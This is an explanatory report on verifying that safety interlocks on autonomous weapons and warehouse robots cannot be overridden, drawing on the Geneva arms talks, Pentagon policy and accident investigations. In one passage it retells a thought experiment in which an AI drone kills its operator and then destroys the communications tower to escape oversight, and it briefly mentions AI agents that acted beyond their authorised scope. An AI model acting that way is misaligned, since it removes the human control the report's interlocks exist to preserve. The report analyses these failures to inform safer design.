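# Verifying that safety constraints on autonomous weapons and robots cannot be overridden

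## What has to be verified, and for whom

A safety constraint is a rule about what a machine must never do. For example, a weapon must not fire unless a person has ordered the shot, and a robot must not keep moving when someone stands in its path. Verifying such a constraint means collecting enough evidence to justify believing that it holds, especially when the rest of the machine's software would otherwise cause the forbidden action.

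Since 2014, diplomats have argued about how much control humans must keep over weapons that find and attack targets on their own. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026, the member states extended the talks for two years without deciding whether new rules will be legally binding, the Turkish outlet Anews reported. Engineers who build factory and warehouse robots face a less lethal form of the problem. They must show that a safety stop works no matter what job the robot is doing.

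### Two machines

Two hypothetical machines can illustrate the terms. One is an armed drone that patrols the perimeter of a military base. Its onboard computer flies the route, points the camera, and detects and tracks vehicles and people. When the computer marks something as a possible target, it sends the picture to an operator in a control station some kilometres away. The gun under the fuselage may fire only if the operator consents to that one shot. The other machine is a warehouse robot, an arm on a wheeled base that carries crates along aisles where people also walk. It scans the floor around it with a laser and must stop before it touches anyone.

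In each machine, the planner is the software that works out the next action needed to complete the mission or task, such as where to fly and what to track, or which crate to fetch and by what route. Planners tend to be large and to change with every update, and if they contain learned components, nobody can check them line by line. The interlock is a separate mechanism that blocks the dangerous action unless stated conditions hold. It outputs a permit signal, for instance a voltage on a wire. Without that voltage, the gun's firing circuit is dead and the robot's motors have no power, so the planner's commands cannot fire the gun or move the robot.

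The drone's interlock gives the permit signal when it holds a genuine, fresh consent message for the target. The robot's interlock gives it while the scanner detects nobody too close. The minimum safe distance depends on how far the robot and the person each travel before the robot stops. Suppose the robot moves at 2 metres per second, the interlock takes a tenth of a second to react, and the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. The robot then travels 0.2 metres before braking starts and another metre while braking. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers almost 1.8 metres in the same 1.1 seconds. The interlock therefore has to cut the permit signal while the two are still about 3 metres apart.

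The trusted part of a machine is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the constraint to hold. In the robot, it consists of the scanner, the circuit that compares distances, the relay that cuts the power, and the brakes. In the drone, it includes the consent button, the cryptographic keys that prove who pressed it, the clock that shows how old the message is, and the firing circuit. It arguably also includes the operator's screen, since an operator who sees a stale or wrong picture consents to something other than what the gun will hit. Designers want to keep the planner out of the trusted part in both machines. If they succeed, the planner can be as complicated as the task requires, and only the small trusted part needs close examination.

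In this report, an override occurs when the dangerous action happens despite the constraint, or when somebody sets the constraint aside. The Pentagon uses the word in nearly the opposite sense, for a safeguard that lets a human overrule the machine. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers weapons that let operators "override operation of the weapon system".

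### Who orders the attack

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The American definition and the one under discussion in Geneva agree on this core. In the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the convention's Group of Governmental Experts adds that a weapon can still be autonomous if a human set the parameters of its targets in advance. Someone who tells a drone to attack any armoured vehicle in a valley has activated an autonomous weapon, and may not know which vehicle it will hit, or when. A remotely operated weapon is uncrewed, and a human orders each of its attacks from a distance.

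The American categories rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress. A weapon's sophistication has little bearing on its category. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that it already met the Pentagon's technical definition of an autonomous weapon. The patrol drone, by contrast, may have excellent image recognition and still be a remotely operated weapon, provided the operator actually orders every shot.

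A machine with a human in the loop cannot attack until the human acts, while one with a human on the loop attacks unless the human steps in. Just Security matches the first roughly to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons and the second to its "operator-supervised autonomous" weapons. The patrol drone has a human in the loop. If its makers changed it to fire after a ten-second countdown unless the operator pressed "abort", the human would be on the loop and the drone would be an autonomous weapon. The two versions might look identical on a quiet day, but if the radio link fails or the operator looks away, the first holds its fire and the second shoots when the countdown ends. An interlock for the first version can treat every fault in the link as a refusal, which makes it much easier to trust.

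The patrol drone's rule is stricter than American policy. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials and commentators often cite a Pentagon requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Practice may be stricter than the directive, at least for now. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, includes a Pentagon official's promise that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The same report describes a targeting doctrine, approved that April, that anticipates systems in which AI starts the action and humans monitor it. The definitions may also change. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic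 Directive on AI* (2026) announced an order for an updated directive.

Diplomats have several phrases for what all of this is meant to protect, including "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This report uses "human control" for all of them, though states have not agreed on what it requires.

### Two meanings of "verification"

In arms control, verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. In computer science, it means analysing whether software behaves as expected. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) notes the conflict and uses only the arms-control sense. The Department of Defense uses the computer-science sense when it requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" of its weapons. "Treaty verification" is a clearer term for the arms-control activity. The most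 demanding engineering method is "formal proof", a mathematical demonstration that a model of a system always satisfies a stated property.

Proving that a weapon's software is correct does not verify compliance with a treaty. People confuse the two partly because both are called verification, but there is a better reason. For most of the history of arms control, obligations concerned objects such as tanks or missiles, and counting them was clearly different from checking software. A rule that a human must order every attack is partly a rule about how software behaves, so a proof about the software can seem to settle whether the treaty is being followed.

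The patrol drone shows why that fails. Suppose its owner publishes the interlock's program with a correct proof that no permit signal ever appears without consent. A rival wants to know whether the drones over the border are running that program, whether the gun has a second wire that bypasses the interlock, and whether either will have changed by next week. The proof cannot establish any of this because it covers only the published program. Conversely, a state could keep its treaty obligations in good faith while its interlock contains a bug that one day fires the gun, and inspectors who looked only for signs of cheating would miss it.

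### Two audiences

Where the statute allows, the authority that judges the warehouse robot can require the manufacturer to hand over circuit diagrams, source code and test logs, and can keep the robot off the market until the answers are satisfactory. Manufacturers can be careless or optimistic, and some lie. But the manufacturer needs the approval, so it has to show that the interlock works, and it has all the information.

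The patrol drone's own side also has an authority of this kind. The Department of Defense requires realistic testing and protection against tampering for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Most autonomous weapons must also be approved by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. These reviewers can see everything they have the clearance and time to read. They worry about malfunction and interference by unauthorised people.

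A rival state worries that the drone's owner, though authorised to control it, will switch the interlock off on purpose. The rival has to judge that risk from whatever access the same owner grants. Mittelsteadt lists several obstacles to verification. Military software is complex, and machine learning makes parts of it unintelligible even to good engineers. An algorithm leaves no visible mark on the machine it runs in. States also guard their code closely because they think it gives them an advantage. For example, in Geneva in September 2026, Türkiye's delegate put on record that nothing in the expert group's report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript.

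The two audiences also need different standards of proof. A safety authority asks how often the interlock will fail. For the rival, Mittelsteadt borrows a test from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, under which verification is good enough if it exposes a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Mittelsteadt assumes a state with enough will and money could deceive inspectors, but he thinks verification is still worth having because a state that is unsure it can escape discovery may decide not to cheat.

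Treaties depend on that assurance. Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that if one state can secretly keep a banned weapon, even states that meant to comply have reason to keep theirs, out of fear. Doubts about verification also give a treaty's opponents a respectable objection, and sometimes a pretext. Such doubts figured prominently in the US Senate's debate before it rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999.

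### One airframe, two weapons

Older arms-control agreements could rely on what an inspector sees. A bomb bay or a hard point under a wing shows that an aircraft can carry weapons, and the absence of both is good evidence that it cannot. By that logic, Altmann writes, a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest rule to verify. Such a ban is not achievable, however, because around 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up. The remaining option is to permit remotely operated weapons and forbid autonomous ones. An inspector cannot tell these apart from the outside, because the same drone, with the same gun and camera, can be either, depending on whether its control software waits for a human command.

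Some existing weapons are already close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can reportedly run an entire mission on its own. An operator must still decide whether it attacks, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. On that account, its design and operating procedure make it a semi-autonomous weapon. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a weapon acted autonomously, even after it has been used. A 2021 United Nations report described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

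Verification depends on whether a rule covers what a weapon can do or what its owner intends to do with it. The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". By contrast, the chair of the expert group in Geneva says in the United Nations transcript that the group's working characterisation depends on capability, and that the purpose for which a system was designed is irrelevant. The capability test is harder to evade by declaring a permitted purpose, but it is also far harder to verify, because the inspector has to establish that the capability is absent from the whole machine. The patrol drone's planner already identifies and selects targets, so only the interlock keeps the drone out of the forbidden category. The chair's remarks do not settle whether a drone counts as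 "capable" when one software update would disable its interlock.

Altmann expects armed forces to reject software inspections as far too intrusive. He adds that a clean result would not last, because the owner could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left. That is a serious problem for Nitze's test. Building a thousand forbidden tanks takes years and is hard to hide, but a state might make a thousand remotely operated drones autonomous with an update. Altmann concludes that confirming compliance in advance is virtually impossible and that it has to be checked after each attack, using protected records. Mittelsteadt is more hopeful about inspection, provided it covers only the subsystems that fire the weapon and traces their commands back to a human. If he is right, a small, separate interlock helps with both audiences, because engineers can prove things about it and its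 owner might be willing to show it to a rival.

Verification starts from the laws of war, whatever the Geneva talks add to them, and the record of constraints that people or machines have overridden. Somebody then has to turn "human control" into a requirement so exact that a given drone either meets it or does not, and build an interlock that holds however strongly the planner's objectives favour the forbidden action. Formal proof comes next, followed by testing and certification of the physical device. A manufacturer or an army can do all of this on its own premises. The later steps need an adversary's cooperation: inspection of the weapon by a rival state, detection of any change after the inspectors leave, and an inquiry after an attack into whether a human ordered it. Determining which claims about human control anyone can verify, and which rest on trust, requires considering all of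 these steps.

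## What the laws of war and the Geneva talks require of human control

International humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces may fight, already applies to autonomous weapons. Russia, the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) all accept this. They disagree about how much human control the existing law requires and whether states need a treaty to require more. The required level of control determines what someone verifying the patrol drone has to check.

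### Duties in an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and direct attacks only at the military targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires practical steps, such as checking what the target is, choosing the weapon and time that will harm the fewest civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

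Suppose the owner of the patrol drone turns it into an autonomous weapon. At noon a commander orders it to destroy any pickup truck carrying a heavy gun within ten kilometres of the base until six. The road is empty at noon, but at four traders set up a market beside it. The rule of distinction requires the drone to tell a machine gun from a length of drainpipe, and engineers can measure how often it gets that wrong. Proportionality is harder, because the law gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. A truck about to fire on the base justifies more risk to bystanders than an abandoned one, and at noon the commander could not know which the drone would find. The rule of precautions requires a person or a machine to notice the market. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law demands, according to *Why is the world struggling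 to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026).

Those who think the law already implies human control point to the people it binds. The protocol places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". By December 2025, the rolling text of the GGE on LAWS, the expert group in Geneva, included the principle that humanitarian law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines. If only humans can owe these duties, they need enough knowledge and power to carry them out. In an NPR report carried by KPBS, *Killer robots*, Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, said that the commander remains responsible for the lawful use of force.

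However, the commander who gave the noon order did plan and decide upon an attack. Artillery crews fire at places they cannot see, and a naval mine may wait for weeks before a ship sets it off. The law restricts both but does not ban either outright, and the protocol sets no maximum time between a human decision and the explosion. The existing duties imply some human control, since nobody can weigh civilian harm without foreseeing roughly what the weapon will hit. But they do not require a person to order every shot, as the patrol drone's rule does.

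### States review their own weapons

Article 36 of the protocol requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This resembles the approval the warehouse robot needs before it goes on sale, except that the state reviews its own weapon. It need not publish the result or follow any particular method. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

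A legal review, like an inspection, can go out of date with the next software update. The December 2025 text therefore asked states to review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the 2 September 2026 debate, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Pakistan's delegate argued that such reviews mattered more for autonomous weapons than for any earlier weapon. Russia's delegate called the provision superfluous, arguing that an ordinary legal review already covers such cases.

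The group did not settle the question of reviewing modified systems. A week after the group adopted its report, the French delegate listed such reviews among the points still missing, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting. The American delegate agreed that the experts needed more time to decide when and how states should review modifications.

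Reviewers also have to decide which parts of a system count as the weapon. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari considers a network in which one sensor finds a target, another machine confirms it and a third attacks it. These roles may change from one attack to the next. Sari warns that a broad definition could subject sensors and computers that are not weapons to Article 36 review merely because they might supply data to an autonomous weapon. But if the patrol drone took its targets from a radar twenty kilometres away, a reviewer who examined only the aircraft would miss the part that selects them.

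### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in 2013 through the British campaign group Article 36, named after the provision on weapons reviews. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude a human who merely presses a button when a light comes on. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed the same year to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons. The meetings became a formal group of governmental experts in 2017. The group adopts its reports by consensus, according to the Congressional Research Service, so any member can block a phrase it dislikes.

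American policy had used the term "human judgment" since 2012. In 2019 the parties agreed that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of weapons must be retained (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). Responsibility is a much weaker condition than control, because a commander can be responsible for a drone that nobody is watching.

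By 2025 the rolling text contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair of the talks, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether this meant that humans could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. If so, the noon order may count as control. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists his questions in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

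When delegates discussed the adopted report in September 2026, they spoke of "control and human judgment". Read literally, the new word order requires only the judgment to be human. Delegates have not said that they intended this, and the Italian delegate said people exercise human judgment and control "directly or indirectly". According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate put on record that the words should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. None of the phrases specifies how late the human decision may come or what the human must know, and somebody has to define both before engineers can test anything.

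### What the experts cut in September 2026

The expert group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, after a final day of bargaining. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the text. Some cuts removed provisions that were already in the December 2025 text, while others removed wording that the chair had first added in the 2026 drafts. The United Nations transcript of 3 September shows that the paragraph on manufacturing was removed a day before the talks ended.

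| Subject | Text of December 2025 | Drafts of summer 2026 | Adopted report | Source for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | Retained | References removed | Human Rights Watch |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Absent | Included | Removed | Human Rights Watch |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States shall refrain, with narrow exceptions | Included, then removed on 3 September | Absent | United Nations |
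| Reviews of modified weapons | States should carry them out | Included | Absent | United Nations |
| Ethical considerations | Humans should give them due regard | Contested | Removed | Human Rights Watch |

Removing design and development shifts the focus to how a state uses a weapon in war. A state does not break a rule about use by keeping a drone in a hangar, so an inspector visiting in peacetime would have little to measure the drone against except the state's legal review, which may be secret. The deleted paragraph on manufacturing would have helped the inspector, because it made possession of certain weapons a breach in itself. The chair explained that he removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He left it for possible future negotiations.

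Pakistan's delegate gave the clearest defence of the four technical terms. Commanders need predictability to judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful, and they need reliability, meaning that the weapon behaves consistently, for that judgment to hold. After an attack, investigators need traceability and explainability to establish what happened and who was accountable.

Russia's delegate objected that nobody had explained what the terms meant or how states would apply them. He offered to work on definitions but would not accept the terms without them. His objection was reasonable, because an inspector cannot test whether a weapon is "predictable" until someone specifies how often, and under which conditions, it may behave in ways its user does not expect. The chair tried to address the objection by adding clarifications to the draft of 3 September. The adopted report contains neither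 the terms nor an agreed plan to define them.

The adopted report still implies some requirement of predictability. In his summary, the chair mentioned a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons, which is hard to meet with a weapon that behaves erratically. The loss of traceability matters more for verification, because if the patrol drone's owner keeps no reliable record of what the operator saw and ordered, a later inquiry may be unable to tell a remotely operated attack from an autonomous one. The December text had also asked states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. The French delegate listed limits of this kind among the subjects that still needed work.

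### A definition that depends on the order

The experts did agree on a definition of the weapons under discussion, after failing to do so for a decade. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report keeps the core of the earlier definition and adds that the system must be "capable of" engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The chair explained on 4 September that "capable of" applies to everything after it, including the loss of life. A drone that could kill is therefore covered even if its owner uses it only against empty vehicles.

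He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". It applies when the people planning an attack have themselves determined the group, such as one particular formation, rather than naming only a class of targets and letting the system choose among them. The noon order for "any pickup truck carrying a heavy gun" names a class, so the drone remains an autonomous weapon. An order to attack the six trucks that the commander has just watched leave a village would apparently fall under the exception.

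This is hard to reconcile with a definition based on capability. The same drone could carry out either order with the same software, and examining the aircraft would not reveal which order it had received. Anyone checking compliance would need a record of the order. The definition is also provisional, because the report allows for future understandings.

### The case for a treaty

The ICRC accepted the July 2026 draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted more than a restatement of existing law. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Because a person may be wounded or trying to surrender, the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks. It also warns that police forces and armed groups may acquire these weapons.

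The ICRC would limit autonomous attacks on objects to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and lose that status once they get off. A tank's status does not change this way, so a weapon restricted to tanks is much less likely to hit something that has become civilian by the time of the strike. The restriction would probably also help verification, because examining a weapon's list of permitted targets is easier than testing whether it can tell when a bus is a lawful target. An earlier rolling text contained a limit to military objects, but the chair had dropped it by July.

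Better technology might reduce the risk of mistakes, but Hinds also thinks, on ethical grounds, that a decision to kill should never come from an algorithm. This objection does not depend on how often the machine is wrong, so test results cannot refute it or show that a state respects the principle.

Austria's delegate argued that without common rules, each state would interpret the law for itself, and he feared a "myriad of national approaches" that would undermine it. He added that another round of discussion would not resolve what the last week of talks had left unresolved. By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, more than half of its membership.

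### The case against new rules

The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In the September debate, the American delegate argued that several draft paragraphs misstated the law. One paragraph prohibited using autonomous weapons if their effects could not be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. The delegate accepted the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects but opposed a new prohibition on something that existing rules already forbade. A new rule that overlaps an old one can cause trouble because lawyers may infer that the old rule left a gap.

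The delegate also objected to the phrase "object of attack by" autonomous weapons, arguing that weapons do not attack anyone and that the text should refer to attacks "by means of" them. Describing the machine as the attacker might make it easier for a commander to deny responsibility for the attack. Some American objections, then, would have tied the weapon more closely to the person responsible for it.

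Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. He considered human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. He also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. Israel has long argued in the Geneva talks that existing law is sufficient and that more automation may make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. If a machine made fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier, more people would die under a ban. But the evidence that it did would come mainly from tests and combat records that the weapon's owner controls, and neither state has offered to let a rival see them.

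Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report sets no new legal standard. Its delegate said that "must" in the text reflects only obligations a state already has, which for Türkiye do not include those of Additional Protocol I. He also did not accept that the wording proves customary law exists, which would bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. This is a respectable legal position, because a state should not acquire treaty obligations by helping to write a non-binding summary, and fewer states would agree to such summaries if it could. But if Türkiye is right, the report adds no obligations for a verifier to check.

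### Two more years of talks

The convention's Seventh Review Conference began on 16 November 2026. The ICRC, the UN Secretary-General and Pope Leo had called for binding rules within a year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules quickly. The United States instead proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines.

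Under the compromise, the expert group is to use its two extra years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, A News reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called in a UN General Assembly committee the month before for negotiations.

Some governments held positions between full support for a treaty and opposition to it. Germany was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but did not rule out other mandates that could win consensus, its foreign ministry told heise online (*Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*). It favours a ban on weapons that are wholly beyond human control and regulation of the others. India wanted more time for deliberation and a forum where states could compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. China asked only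 for a mandate that everyone could accept.

The consensus rule lets opponents of a treaty block it, but it also keeps them in the talks. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could be stricter but would not bind the states that stayed away, which might include the main producers of the weapons. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, still warned that moving the talks outside the convention could split the effort.

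### American policy and a supplier's limits

Until states agree on more, national policy supplies much of the detail. The Pentagon's 2023 directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgment and adds more specific requirements. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment reserved to the operator. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. These limits on attacks are more concrete than the Geneva phrases, and testers could check them on a test range.

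The under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development. A second approval is required before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense may also waive it for urgent military need, but may not waive the legal review.

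The waiver is reasonable from a general's point of view, because the need for such weapons is most urgent in a war, when there may be no time for a committee's review. But that is also when a rival most wants to know that the review took place. The directive is internal policy, and the update that the White House has ordered may change any of it.

The United States has made one relevant commitment jointly with a rival, China. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not cover conventional weapons or the computers that might be used to warn a president of an attack. It is a political declaration by two leaders, one of whom has since left office, and it gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance.

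Suppliers can impose limits too. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow every lawful use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused to permit its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to attack targets without a human. The Pentagon answered that elected governments and the law, rather than a contractor, should decide how the armed forces operate. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. In November 2026, Mother Jones still named Claude among the tools the Pentagon was using in the war against Iran.

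Both sides have serious arguments, since a supplier knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does, but voters did not choose the supplier. In any case, a contract term is a weak constraint on weapons, because the buyer can turn to another company and the supplier can enforce its terms only if it can see how the buyer uses the model. That is difficult on a classified network, and a foreign government sees even less than the supplier does.

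### Who would check

None of these arrangements gives one state the right to verify what another does with its weapons. The December 2025 text leaves legal reviews to each state, encourages states to exchange practices voluntarily, and requires "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may have broken humanitarian law. Russia's delegate described a later version of the paragraph on investigations as interference in domestic affairs and wanted it deleted. Pakistan's delegate replied that the paragraph prescribed no institution or procedure and that "internal" was the operative word. The chair then amended the paragraph to avoid dictating internal matters to states.

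According to the automatic transcript, the French delegate listed "verification measures" among the contents of the adopted report. This probably meant the legal reviews and tests that states conduct on their own weapons. The chair's summary to the same meeting covers the definition, the prohibitions, human control, risk reduction and accountability, but doesn't mention inspections or any outside body. The American delegate came closest to proposing verification between states, with a voluntary exchange about how each state applies the law to these weapons, which the delegate called a measure for confidence and transparency. The patrol drone's owner could use such an exchange to describe the drone's interlock to a rival, but the rival would have to trust the description.

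In November the members also failed to hold their scheduled five-yearly review of how they have implemented the convention's existing protocols. Russia used the consensus rule to block the conference's regular business, heise online reported.

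## How safety constraints have been overridden

A rule about human control is only as good as the mechanism that enforces it, and many such mechanisms have failed. Some of the best-documented failures involved a cancer treatment machine, a test car, factory machines and an air-defence missile system. They point to five routes by which people or machines override a constraint:

1. Another objective outweighs the constraint.
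2. The owner or user switches the constraint off.
3. A command reaches the dangerous function by a path the constraint does not cover.
4. Somebody changes the software later, and the constraint no longer holds.
5. A human consents without judging.

One accident can involve several of these, as a fatal crash in Arizona did.

### Another objective outweighs the constraint

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*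 (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | 72 km/h | The classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each switch discards the record of her movement |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | The software predicts a stationary object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
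| 1.2 | 70 km/h | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | The operator takes the wheel |

Uber suppressed the braking on purpose because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software had one second to confirm the hazard or find another path, and the operator had a chance to take over during that time. If the hazard remained and the hardest braking Uber allowed could still prevent a collision, the car would brake. If it couldn't, the car would sound an alarm and slow gently, even though braking hard might have made the impact less severe. The worry was reasonable, since a car that stops suddenly for no reason is also dangerous. But suppressing the braking put smooth driving ahead of protecting a pedestrian when a crash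 was about a second away.

The NTSB found that this design increased the risk of testing on public roads, but it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The board thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact.

The software was working as Uber had designed it. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) attributes most computer-related accidents to omissions and other errors in the requirements, and relatively few to coding errors. A proof that Uber's code met its specification would not have revealed the problem. A trial on a closed track, with a dummy crossing away from a crosswalk and an operator who did nothing, would probably have exposed it.

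A better-known story about competing objectives comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then head of AI test and operations at the US Air Force, who spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The society's summary of his talk described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could forbid an attack. According to the summary, the drone killed the operator because the operator's refusals kept it from earning points. After its trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

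News outlets around the world reported the story as a real simulation. The Air Force denied running one. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, although he still considered the outcome plausible.

The story illustrates what can go wrong if a planner's reward for destroying targets exceeds its penalty for breaking a rule. Its second design error is easier to fix. Destroying the tower helps the drone only if it is allowed to fire without a signal from the operator. The patrol drone's interlock blocks firing when no signal arrives, so destroying the tower would disable its gun. Engineers could check for this error by cutting the radio link and seeing whether a permit signal can still appear.

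The drone story is a thought experiment. Nobody trained the drone in it, so there are no results to show whether any drone has behaved this way or how likely one is to do so. In 2026, AI companies disclosed real incidents in which their agents acted outside their authorised scope, but these involved computer systems rather than weapons.

### The owner or user switches it off

Uber's car had a second means of stopping, an automatic emergency brake built in by Volvo, but Uber disabled this brake whenever its own system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and because the brakes could not rank conflicting commands.

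Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path across the road. Volvo's emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed in its simulations that the sensors worked perfectly. Still, the NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's brake available alongside its own system, so the incompatibility was evidently solvable. A reviewer could have caught the gap before the crash by asking which factory safety systems Uber had disabled and what had replaced each one.

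In factories, people disable safeguards far more often. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, studied the practice in metalworking firms for Germany's statutory accident insurers, whose umbrella body is now called DGUV. The 940 people who answered their general questionnaire estimated that just under 37 per cent of protective devices were permanently or temporarily out of action. The firms' safety specialists estimated slightly under a third.

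The researchers also collected details of 202 machines on which somebody had defeated a safeguard. According to DGUV's full report, 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents happened on these machines, though the missing protection did not necessarily cause all of them. The firms tolerated the practice in almost 60 per cent of cases.

Many of the workers had understandable reasons, such as guards slowing them down or blocking their view of the work. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the machines whose guards were defeated for automatic running or for setting up, the job could not be done safely with the guard in place. But workers who disabled a guard for one task usually left it disabled when the machine returned to automatic running. They also thought the danger was small. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated it 2.5 on average, while safety inspectors rated it 4.2. The researchers suggest that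 operators had grown used to nothing going wrong.

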